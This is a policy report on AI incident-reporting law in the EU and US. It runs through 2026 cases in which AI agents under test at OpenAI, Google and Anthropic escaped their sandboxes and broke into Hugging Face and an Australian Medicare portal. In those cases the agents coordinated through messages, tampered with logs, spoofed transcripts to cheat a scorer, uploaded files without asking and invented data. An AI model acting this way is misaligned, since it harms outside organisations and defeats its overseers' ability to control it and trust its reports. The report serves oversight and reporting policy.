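Under the Code, a provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A root cause analysis can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it should be able to describe the outputs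 that led to the incident, the inputs, any safeguards that failed and any other contributing factors.

An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A rollback might achieve much of this long before anyone understands the cause. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days but could then offer only an early assessment of what had gone wrong. The Code allows for incomplete information by requiring providers to record what they still lack.

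Signatories also agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. This is sensible, since users' posts exposed several of the chatbot faults.

In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, criticised the form for having no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. The firm also noted the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report before it is sure of the cause.

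The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. An intrusion that does little damage may therefore have a deadline under the Code without legally being a serious incident. The Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. The question began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems.

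The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, added powers over some finished AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data and documents. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs on the usual schedule, but only if it arrives in time.

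### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. The provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on sale) in the country where it occurred.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. At the latest, the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or sooner for more urgent kinds. The text also refers to awareness by the deployer (the business that uses the system) "where applicable", so the provider's time limit may start when the deployer learns of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first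 and complete it later.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting, but the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This restriction clearly covers an engineer removing instructions from the live system one by one to see which matter. It is less clear whether it covers an emergency rollback, which is meant to limit harm rather than to investigate. A provider can avoid most of the problem by saving a working copy of the faulty version, with its settings and logs, before changing anything.

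artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it. But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until the first of those dates, a company can argue that Article 73 applies to nobody because no system is legally high-risk yet. This is probably the better reading, though a regulator could cite the article's own starting date against it.

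An update can bring an old system under the high-risk rules, which will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A company may have no duty to report an old hiring tool's failures until it significantly redesigns the tool. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

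The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft the following month and announced it in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft (European Commission, 2025) excludes the Article 55 duty, so it is of limited use to developers of models such as GPT-4o.

Both the Act and the draft are meant to prevent double reporting. If another EU law already requires equivalent reports, the provider files an AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental rights rules. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity directive as an example. The same applies to medical devices, so a provider would normally report a faulty diagnosis under the device rules.

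### Three US states with one definition

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier models. These are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- **A security breach that injures someone.** An unauthorised person gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
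- **A catastrophe.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **A loss of control that injures someone.** The law does not define loss of control.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

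A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

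Only deception can meet the definition without actual harm. An update that made a model praise Hitler, as Grok did in July 2025, would not by itself meet any part of it.

New York and Illinois have largely copied these terms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an incident in almost the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely tracks both earlier laws. The main difference for incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in both states, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

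The reports can be very short. California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information. Neither state requires the developer to identify the model version, a recent update or the cause. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, even if it finds the root cause a month later.

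Californians cannot obtain the incident reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to match an incident to an update from these summaries.

Both laws also require a public report when a developer releases "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. New weights might qualify, but a new line in a system prompt probably would not, although the Grok and Claude Code cases show how much such a line can change a system's behaviour.

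No federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI systems break out of a test environment, as Fischer and Presta observed at the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, but the accord is not a statute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework. California and New York would let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead if it were at least as strict.

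### Medical devices: reporting before anyone is hurt

Federal law does require reports about AI in medical devices. Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers software that counts as a device as well as physical equipment. A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it has information that reasonably suggests either of two things:

- its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or
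- its device malfunctioned, and would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if the malfunction happened again.

A malfunction includes any failure to perform as intended. If an update causes a scanner's software to miss some strokes, the manufacturer may have to report it even if a doctor caught every error in time. Neither the EU's definition of a serious incident nor the state laws contain a general rule of this kind.

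The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report an event to the FDA. It has five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has made a written request for faster reports. Hospitals must separately report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Unlike a developer in California, a manufacturer that later obtains information missing from its first report must send it to the FDA. Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must generally also notify the FDA within ten working days of starting the correction.

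The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates the value and limits of these reports. Its maker added AI to the device in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. The device's current owner said there was no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

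The reports are unconfirmed, and the count does not show how many operations involved the device in each period. More use, or more awareness among surgeons, could explain part of the increase. To attribute the increase to the AI, an investigator would need the rate per operation and the software version in each case, and would ideally replay the recorded data through the old and new software. But the reports gave outsiders a before-and-after comparison to start from, and nothing similar exists for chatbots.

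### Changes that regulators approve in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device usually needs a new FDA review, which works poorly for software that changes every few weeks. Since December 2022, federal law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release the updates described in the plan without another submission.

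The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

Suppose a plan lets the maker of a stroke detector retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The maker can release an update that finds 96% of them, but not one that finds 93%. It also can't release an update that teaches the software to detect tumours, because the plan doesn't cover that.

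The plan helps limit unsanctioned behaviour because somebody has to write down which changes are acceptable before seeing the results. A protocol with a fixed limit on sycophancy would have made it harder for OpenAI to decide to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o. But an update can pass every test in the protocol and still introduce a fault, so the duty to report malfunctions still applies to updates made under a plan.

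Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers therefore have a reason to describe likely updates early.

### When the clock starts

An investigation can take weeks, so the event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the period's length. Suppose an AI system injures somebody on day 0, and the injury is serious enough to be reportable under every law. The company hears of the injury on day 2. On day 12 it finds from its logs that the system was probably involved. On day 40 its engineers reproduce the behaviour and confirm that an update caused it.

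| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Day 12, because a causal link is now likely |
| New York and Illinois | Day 15 |
| EU Code of Practice | Day 27 |
| California | Day 27 if "discovering" the incident means learning of the probable link, or day 55 if it means confirming it |
| US medical devices | Day 42, or sooner if the case is urgent |

If a reporting deadline runs from a company's own determination that an incident has occurred, the company can gain time by investigating slowly or avoiding writing down a conclusion. New York guards against this by also counting from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, much as NHTSA does with recalls. California's word "discovering" leaves more room for argument.

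Reporting early also carries a risk, because the first explanation may be wrong. xAI, for instance, changed its account of Grok's antisemitic posts within three days. If an authority acts on an early guess, it may order the wrong fix or reassure the public too soon. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which gives developers some protection when they report early.

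The Code of Practice has the best reporting schedule because it requires providers to report the facts about the harm first and the root cause later, with regular updates in between. But the 60-day limit for the final report starts only when the incident is resolved, so a provider that never fully resolves it can keep sending updates without filing a final report.

### An invented case: the refund agent

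Suppose a clothing retailer that sells in the EU and the United States uses an AI agent for customer service. A software firm built the agent on a frontier model from a large developer. The retailer lets the agent issue refunds within 30 days of a purchase. After the developer updates the model, the agent starts giving late refunds to customers who claim that a manager promised them an exception. In the nine days before the finance department notices, it issues 4,000 of these refunds, averaging $60, which cost the retailer $240,000.

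An update caused this unsanctioned behaviour, but the retailer, the software firm and the developer probably do not have to report it to anyone.

| Duty | Does it apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and the loss is small for "serious harm to property" | The agent refuses refunds more often to customers of one ethnic origin, which could breach EU equality law |
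| EU, Article 73 | No. Refunds are not a high-risk use | The agent assesses people's creditworthiness, once the high-risk rules apply |
| California, New York and Illinois | No. There was no injury, and the catastrophe threshold is about 4,000 times the loss | The model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
| US medical device rules | No | The software is a medical device, and a similar error could seriously injure a patient |
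| Data protection law | No, if the agent disclosed no personal data | The agent sends one customer's order history to another |

The last possibility is the most realistic. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach is a security breach that leads to personal data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The organisation that decides how the data are used, here the retailer, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Its suppliers must inform it of a breach without undue delay. Every US state also has its own breach law, with its own definition and deadline. A single misdirected email could therefore create a duty to report, even though $240,000 in mistaken refunds did not.

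Without a reporting duty, the contracts determine who has to tell whom. The retailer may not know that the model changed, and the developer may not know about the refunds. If the same update affected 100 retailers, each could treat the problem as isolated, and nobody would have to add up the losses. Even their combined losses of $24 million would be far below the states' threshold.

### Whether the definitions should be wider

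The refund case supports a wider definition, because many small failures with one cause can reveal a serious fault earlier than a single disaster would. Reports from several customers would also narrow the search for the cause, as complaints to Tesla did in 2021. Fischer and Presta add that none of the AI breakouts known by late November 2026 clearly met the states' definition, which left companies to decide how, when and what to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises California's high threshold for harm and notes that it is unclear what will happen after a report is made.

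Another gap concerns near misses, which the Code of Practice defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the Code, providers report data on near misses only when they are connected with a serious incident that did happen, so even repeated near misses do not have to be reported on their own.

The main objections to reporting duties are the burden of compliance and the volume of reports. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it acknowledged that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million contains something its developer did not approve, a duty to report every case would produce 1,000 reports a day. Most would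 describe harmless behaviour, such as ChatGPT's goblins. The FDA already receives more than two million device reports a year, and a rare pattern can be hard to find among so many.

A vague definition would make this worse, because cautious companies would report nearly everything and others almost nothing. The number of reports would then depend more on a company's lawyers than on its software. Companies also worry that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The states keep reports confidential to address this, but that prevents customers and researchers from learning from them.

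Medical device law offers a workable compromise. It requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. This test excludes mentions of goblins but could include an agent that ignores spending limits. The FDA also lets manufacturers of many devices report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of individually. AI developers could do the same for lesser faults, listing the model version and the date of the last update for each group. These summaries would cost much less than individual reports and still let regulators notice when several failures began with the same change.

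## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: what governments were told

In 2026 AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of several outside organisations. Most of these intrusions happened while developers were training or testing models, not after an update to a deployed product. This report covers them because they were the first real test of how AI developers report incidents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail, with little clear guidance from the law.

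| Developer and target | When the developer knew | First known notice | Was the system deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | No. It was an internal test, and a research prototype did most of the damage |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By 12 August | The agency that runs the portal, on 10 September | No. The model was for internal use only |
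| Google: three companies | Nearly two months before the public | The public, after a newspaper asked | The intrusions happened in an outside lab's test |
| Anthropic: three organisations | By July | The public, in July | No. They happened in testing |

### Hugging Face: a week to notice, a day to tell

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some internal data.

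The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its own network, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking them to the intrusion. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

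*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face went public. By OpenAI's dates, it was unaware of that role for four of the five days, so the delay was mainly due to its failure to detect it sooner. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation similarly said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

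OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, blocked the routes they knew of and let testing resume on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response had not known how significant the agents' messages were.

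The prototype was never meant for release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, without the safeguards OpenAI builds into its products. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This suggests that the prompt and software strongly affect how such a model behaves, though only OpenAI has reported the result.

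### Medicare: a month's delay, then an email

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search old training and test runs.

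This case is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws most of this timeline from those documents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, adds the contacts with the signals agency and OpenAI.

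| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
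| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

OpenAI notified the agency 83 days after the breach. The company was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, and knew about it for at least 29 before telling the agency. The government was also slow, taking 12 days to get in touch after OpenAI's email offered a briefing. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to a channel that outsiders use to report bugs, which probably made it look less urgent than a break-in by OpenAI's own software.

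OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Smalley and Greig report that it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

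A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice and regular updates in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The company was also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025.

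OpenAI has described the setting of the breach in two ways. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) places it in training, while Pearlman reports that it happened during an evaluation. The model was not deployed in either account.

The breach also affected crime statistics in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI did not report a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access" and so fell below its threshold for disclosure. According to Information Age's timeline, however, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute just before it turned to Medicare. Even a report of a failed attempt would have been a useful warning, but disclosure was voluntary, and OpenAI alone decided whether to tell the institute.

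### Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude

Much less is public about the other two cases. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta's criticism is about informing the public, which is a separate matter from notifying the three companies. Unlike in OpenAI's case, one organisation built the model and another ran it, so a reporting rule has to settle which of them reports. The developer may also depend on the lab for the logs.

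Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had not named them by late September. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". His remark is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic reports incidents in practice, because he was describing a hypothetical case and a rival was in trouble for the same thing.

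### Early partial notice or late complete notice

Waiting to report has some merit. OpenAI was searching billions of runs, and a search that large produces false alarms. A company that reports every suspicion will waste agencies' time.

An early notice may also need correcting, as OpenAI's first one about Hugging Face did. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model". A week later it said the second was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and added that agents had used four accounts on other services. Its account of the motive changed too. The first notice described agents stealing test answers, but by August OpenAI had found that many already had the answers and carried on because they wrongly expected the scoring software to reject them.

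None of these corrections did any obvious harm, because OpenAI had labelled the findings preliminary. The early contact also allowed the companies to work out what had happened. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records. Each company had only part of the evidence, so neither could have produced a complete account by waiting and working alone.

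OpenAI gained very little from the delay in Australia. Its email was five paragraphs long, and it could presumably have written most of them in August. The flaw stayed in the portal for another month, during which anyone else might have found it. Kwon also favoured earlier notice, telling the inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

The strongest reason for delay applies only to telling the public. An announcement before the agency had fixed the flaw could have attracted attackers, and government staff worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. It would be sensible to tell the affected organisation at once, with whatever is known, and to publish after it has fixed the flaw.

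### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI's technical report covers May to July and is the fullest account of what happened inside the company. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI also let METR, which evaluates AI models, study how the agents had behaved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

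The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains much of the motive. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore cannot assume that such agents' transcripts are complete and accurate, as they usually could with a car's logs.

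METR's independence was limited. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI set the period in scope, 7 to 13 July, and that METR mostly kept to it. The warnings of May and June came before that week, and the slow detection came after it. These events matter most in judging whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, and OpenAI's own account is still the main source on them. Six days was also a short time to review 70,000 messages, though it was enough to show that outsiders can do this kind of work quickly.

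Anthropic investigated its own incidents and published its findings, which Fischer and Presta call comprehensive. Readers cannot compare those findings with the victims' records, as they can in the Hugging Face case, because the three organisations have not been named.

In late July, before its work at OpenAI, METR had proposed a more regular process. Companies would log every incident in which agents clearly defy their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the causes of the worst ones in more depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. An outside inquiry would be more useful if the investigators chose which period to examine.

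### What the European Commission had done by December

News reports have often run the stages of the European response together, and the differences between them matter.

The first was notification. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office.

The Commission then sent requests for information. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests. A request does not imply a finding against the company that receives it.

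In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic public. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission has not publicly confirmed this judgement. Virkkunen did say that the first requests included, among other things, a question about whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

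The next stage would be formal investigations, but none had opened by 6 December. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that they could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Fischer and Presta wrote in November that the AI Office had opened an investigation, but it was not a formal one.

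### Whether the AI Act covers a test that went wrong

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Nobody died or was hurt, and no critical infrastructure failed, so the intrusion arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission reads the definition more broadly, to include cybersecurity breaches, but that reading is only guidance.

Even if that argument succeeds, it removes only the duty to report. Companies with that duty must also evaluate and limit their models' risks, and they can fail to do so even if no serious incident occurs. According to Bloomberg's sources, the intrusions could count as such a failure, because OpenAI and Anthropic may not have properly assessed the risks of their internal research.

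Lawyers' second objection would apply to both duties. The Act exempts research, including testing before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened in tests. OpenAI has a good case for the prototype, which it never meant to sell, but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market.

The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but these damaged other people's systems. If it applied anyway, a developer could avoid the rules for its most capable models by keeping them internal, where they may run with fewer safeguards than its products. No court has ruled on any of this, and the wording partly supports each side.

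Fischer and Presta point out that the main US federal computer crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to apply when no person directed the agent. Most of the intrusions also exposed no personal data, so they would not have triggered data breach laws either.

### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its word for behaviour that departs from what people intended. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) gives examples that include models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. None of these has to cause harm to count, so the framework is much broader than the legal definitions and could capture near misses.

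OpenAI published six reports with it, all from training or evaluation. They included these cases:

- An unreleased research model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints.
- An agent had worked out an answer with code but needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model told itself to invent missing data.

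In the second case, the agent took an unapproved action outside its test, as happened on a larger scale at Hugging Face. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026), Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs the security company Gray Swan AI, offered a common explanation: models learn to get good evaluations, so a model that has cheated has a reason to hide it. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gives a similar account of why agents cheat, and shows that the prototype probed its test environment more often as one of its training runs progressed. This is a correlation, and OpenAI did not report testing the suspected cause by retraining the model without it.

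Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides what counts, when to publish and how much to include, and nobody outside can check for omissions. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least a month when it published the six reports, but had not made it public. It had a fair reason to keep quiet that week, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, but readers of the six reports could not tell that a more serious case was missing.

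## Explaining learned behaviour to compliance staff and supervisors

Compliance staff, who check that a company follows the law and its own rules, usually have to approve its account of an incident before the company reports it to an authority. Few of them are engineers. They need to know what happened, why, whom it affected and how the company knows it has stopped.

Suppose a bank has a customer service chatbot that runs on a vendor's model and is allowed to waive small fees. After the vendor updates the model, the chatbot waives a fee in 2.1% of 40,000 chats instead of the usual 0.3%. The bank rolls back the update, and the old rate returns.

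The bank can establish what happened by counting. The chatbot waived 840 fees, and at the old rate it would have waived about 120, so about 720 waivers were extra. The bank can count the 840 exactly but has to estimate the 120. If it measured the old rate over a similar number of chats, then allowing for ordinary variation, there were between about 690 and 750 extra waivers.

The bank's records identify the 840 customers but don't show which of them would have received a waiver anyway. Staff should also check whether the chatbot favoured some groups of customers, because unequal treatment could be a more serious legal problem than the lost fees.

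The bank keeps counting waivers after the rollback to confirm that the behaviour has stopped. In the first 10,000 chats, it should see about 30 waivers at the old rate or about 210 at the faulty one, so the two are easy to tell apart. But to detect a small remaining increase, from 0.3% to 0.4%, the bank would need about 55,000 chats from before the update and as many from after the rollback.

It is harder to say why the chatbot waived the fees, partly because "why" can mean three different things.

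### Three meanings of "why"

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the bank knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which change caused the behaviour? | Rollback, ablation, or retraining without the suspect change | Something in the vendor's update |
| Which process inside the model produced it? | Measurements of the model's activations, and experiments that alter them | Nothing |
| Why did nobody foresee it? | Test plans, test results, reviewers' notes and release decisions | Only what the vendor tells it |

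The evidence about the change is good, because the rate rose with the update and fell with the rollback. The bank should still check that nothing else, such as a fee promotion, began and ended on the same dates. It can also send the same saved messages to both versions and compare the results.

The process inside the model is much harder to establish. The new version might, for example, treat any complaint about a fee as a sign of financial hardship. To show this, the vendor would first have to find a pattern of activations that represents hardship, and model diffing can suggest where to look. The vendor would then have to suppress that pattern and see whether the waivers became rarer.

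Researchers at Anthropic have partly traced the steps between a prompt and an answer in one of the company's models. A paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, calls this "a glimpse" into the model (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*). The tracing covers how the model handles a specific prompt, but the bank wants to explain a pattern across thousands of chats.

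A company can investigate why nobody foresaw the behaviour even if its model is impossible to interpret, because the reasons are in documents and people's memories. OpenAI could not prove what had made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could explain that none of its release tests measured flattery. Compliance staff are well qualified to judge such an explanation because it concerns procedures rather than neural networks.

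### What attribution methods explain

Banks already have tools for explaining a model's output. The best known is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 50 when given no information about them, 60 when given only their income, 45 when given only their debts, and 70 when given both.

Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after debts, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5. Debts subtract 5 points if they come first and add 10 if they come after income, so their SHAP value is 2.5. The two values add up to 20, the difference between 50 and 70.

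Now suppose an update lowers the same applicant's score to 60, and SHAP credits income and debts with 5 points each. An analyst can see that income counts for much less than before. But SHAP explains only one output of one version, so comparing the two explanations does not show whether new training data, a different training method or a bug reduced the weight of income.

Two other common methods have the same limitation. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. That is useful to the applicant, but it does not help the bank find out why last month's version would have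 approved the mortgage.

These explanations can also misrepresent how the model reached the single output they describe, or change drastically after a small change to the input. There is no generally accepted measure of whether they are correct. These problems are worse for chatbots, because the input is a whole conversation and the answer can vary from one run to the next.

### Asking the model for its reasons

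If the bank asks the chatbot why it waived the fees, the answer may be unreliable. Once the bank has rolled back the update, it would be asking a different version from the one that waived them. Even the version responsible may give a false answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has given its answer. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information that led to the answer, so the explanation may be plausible but wrong.

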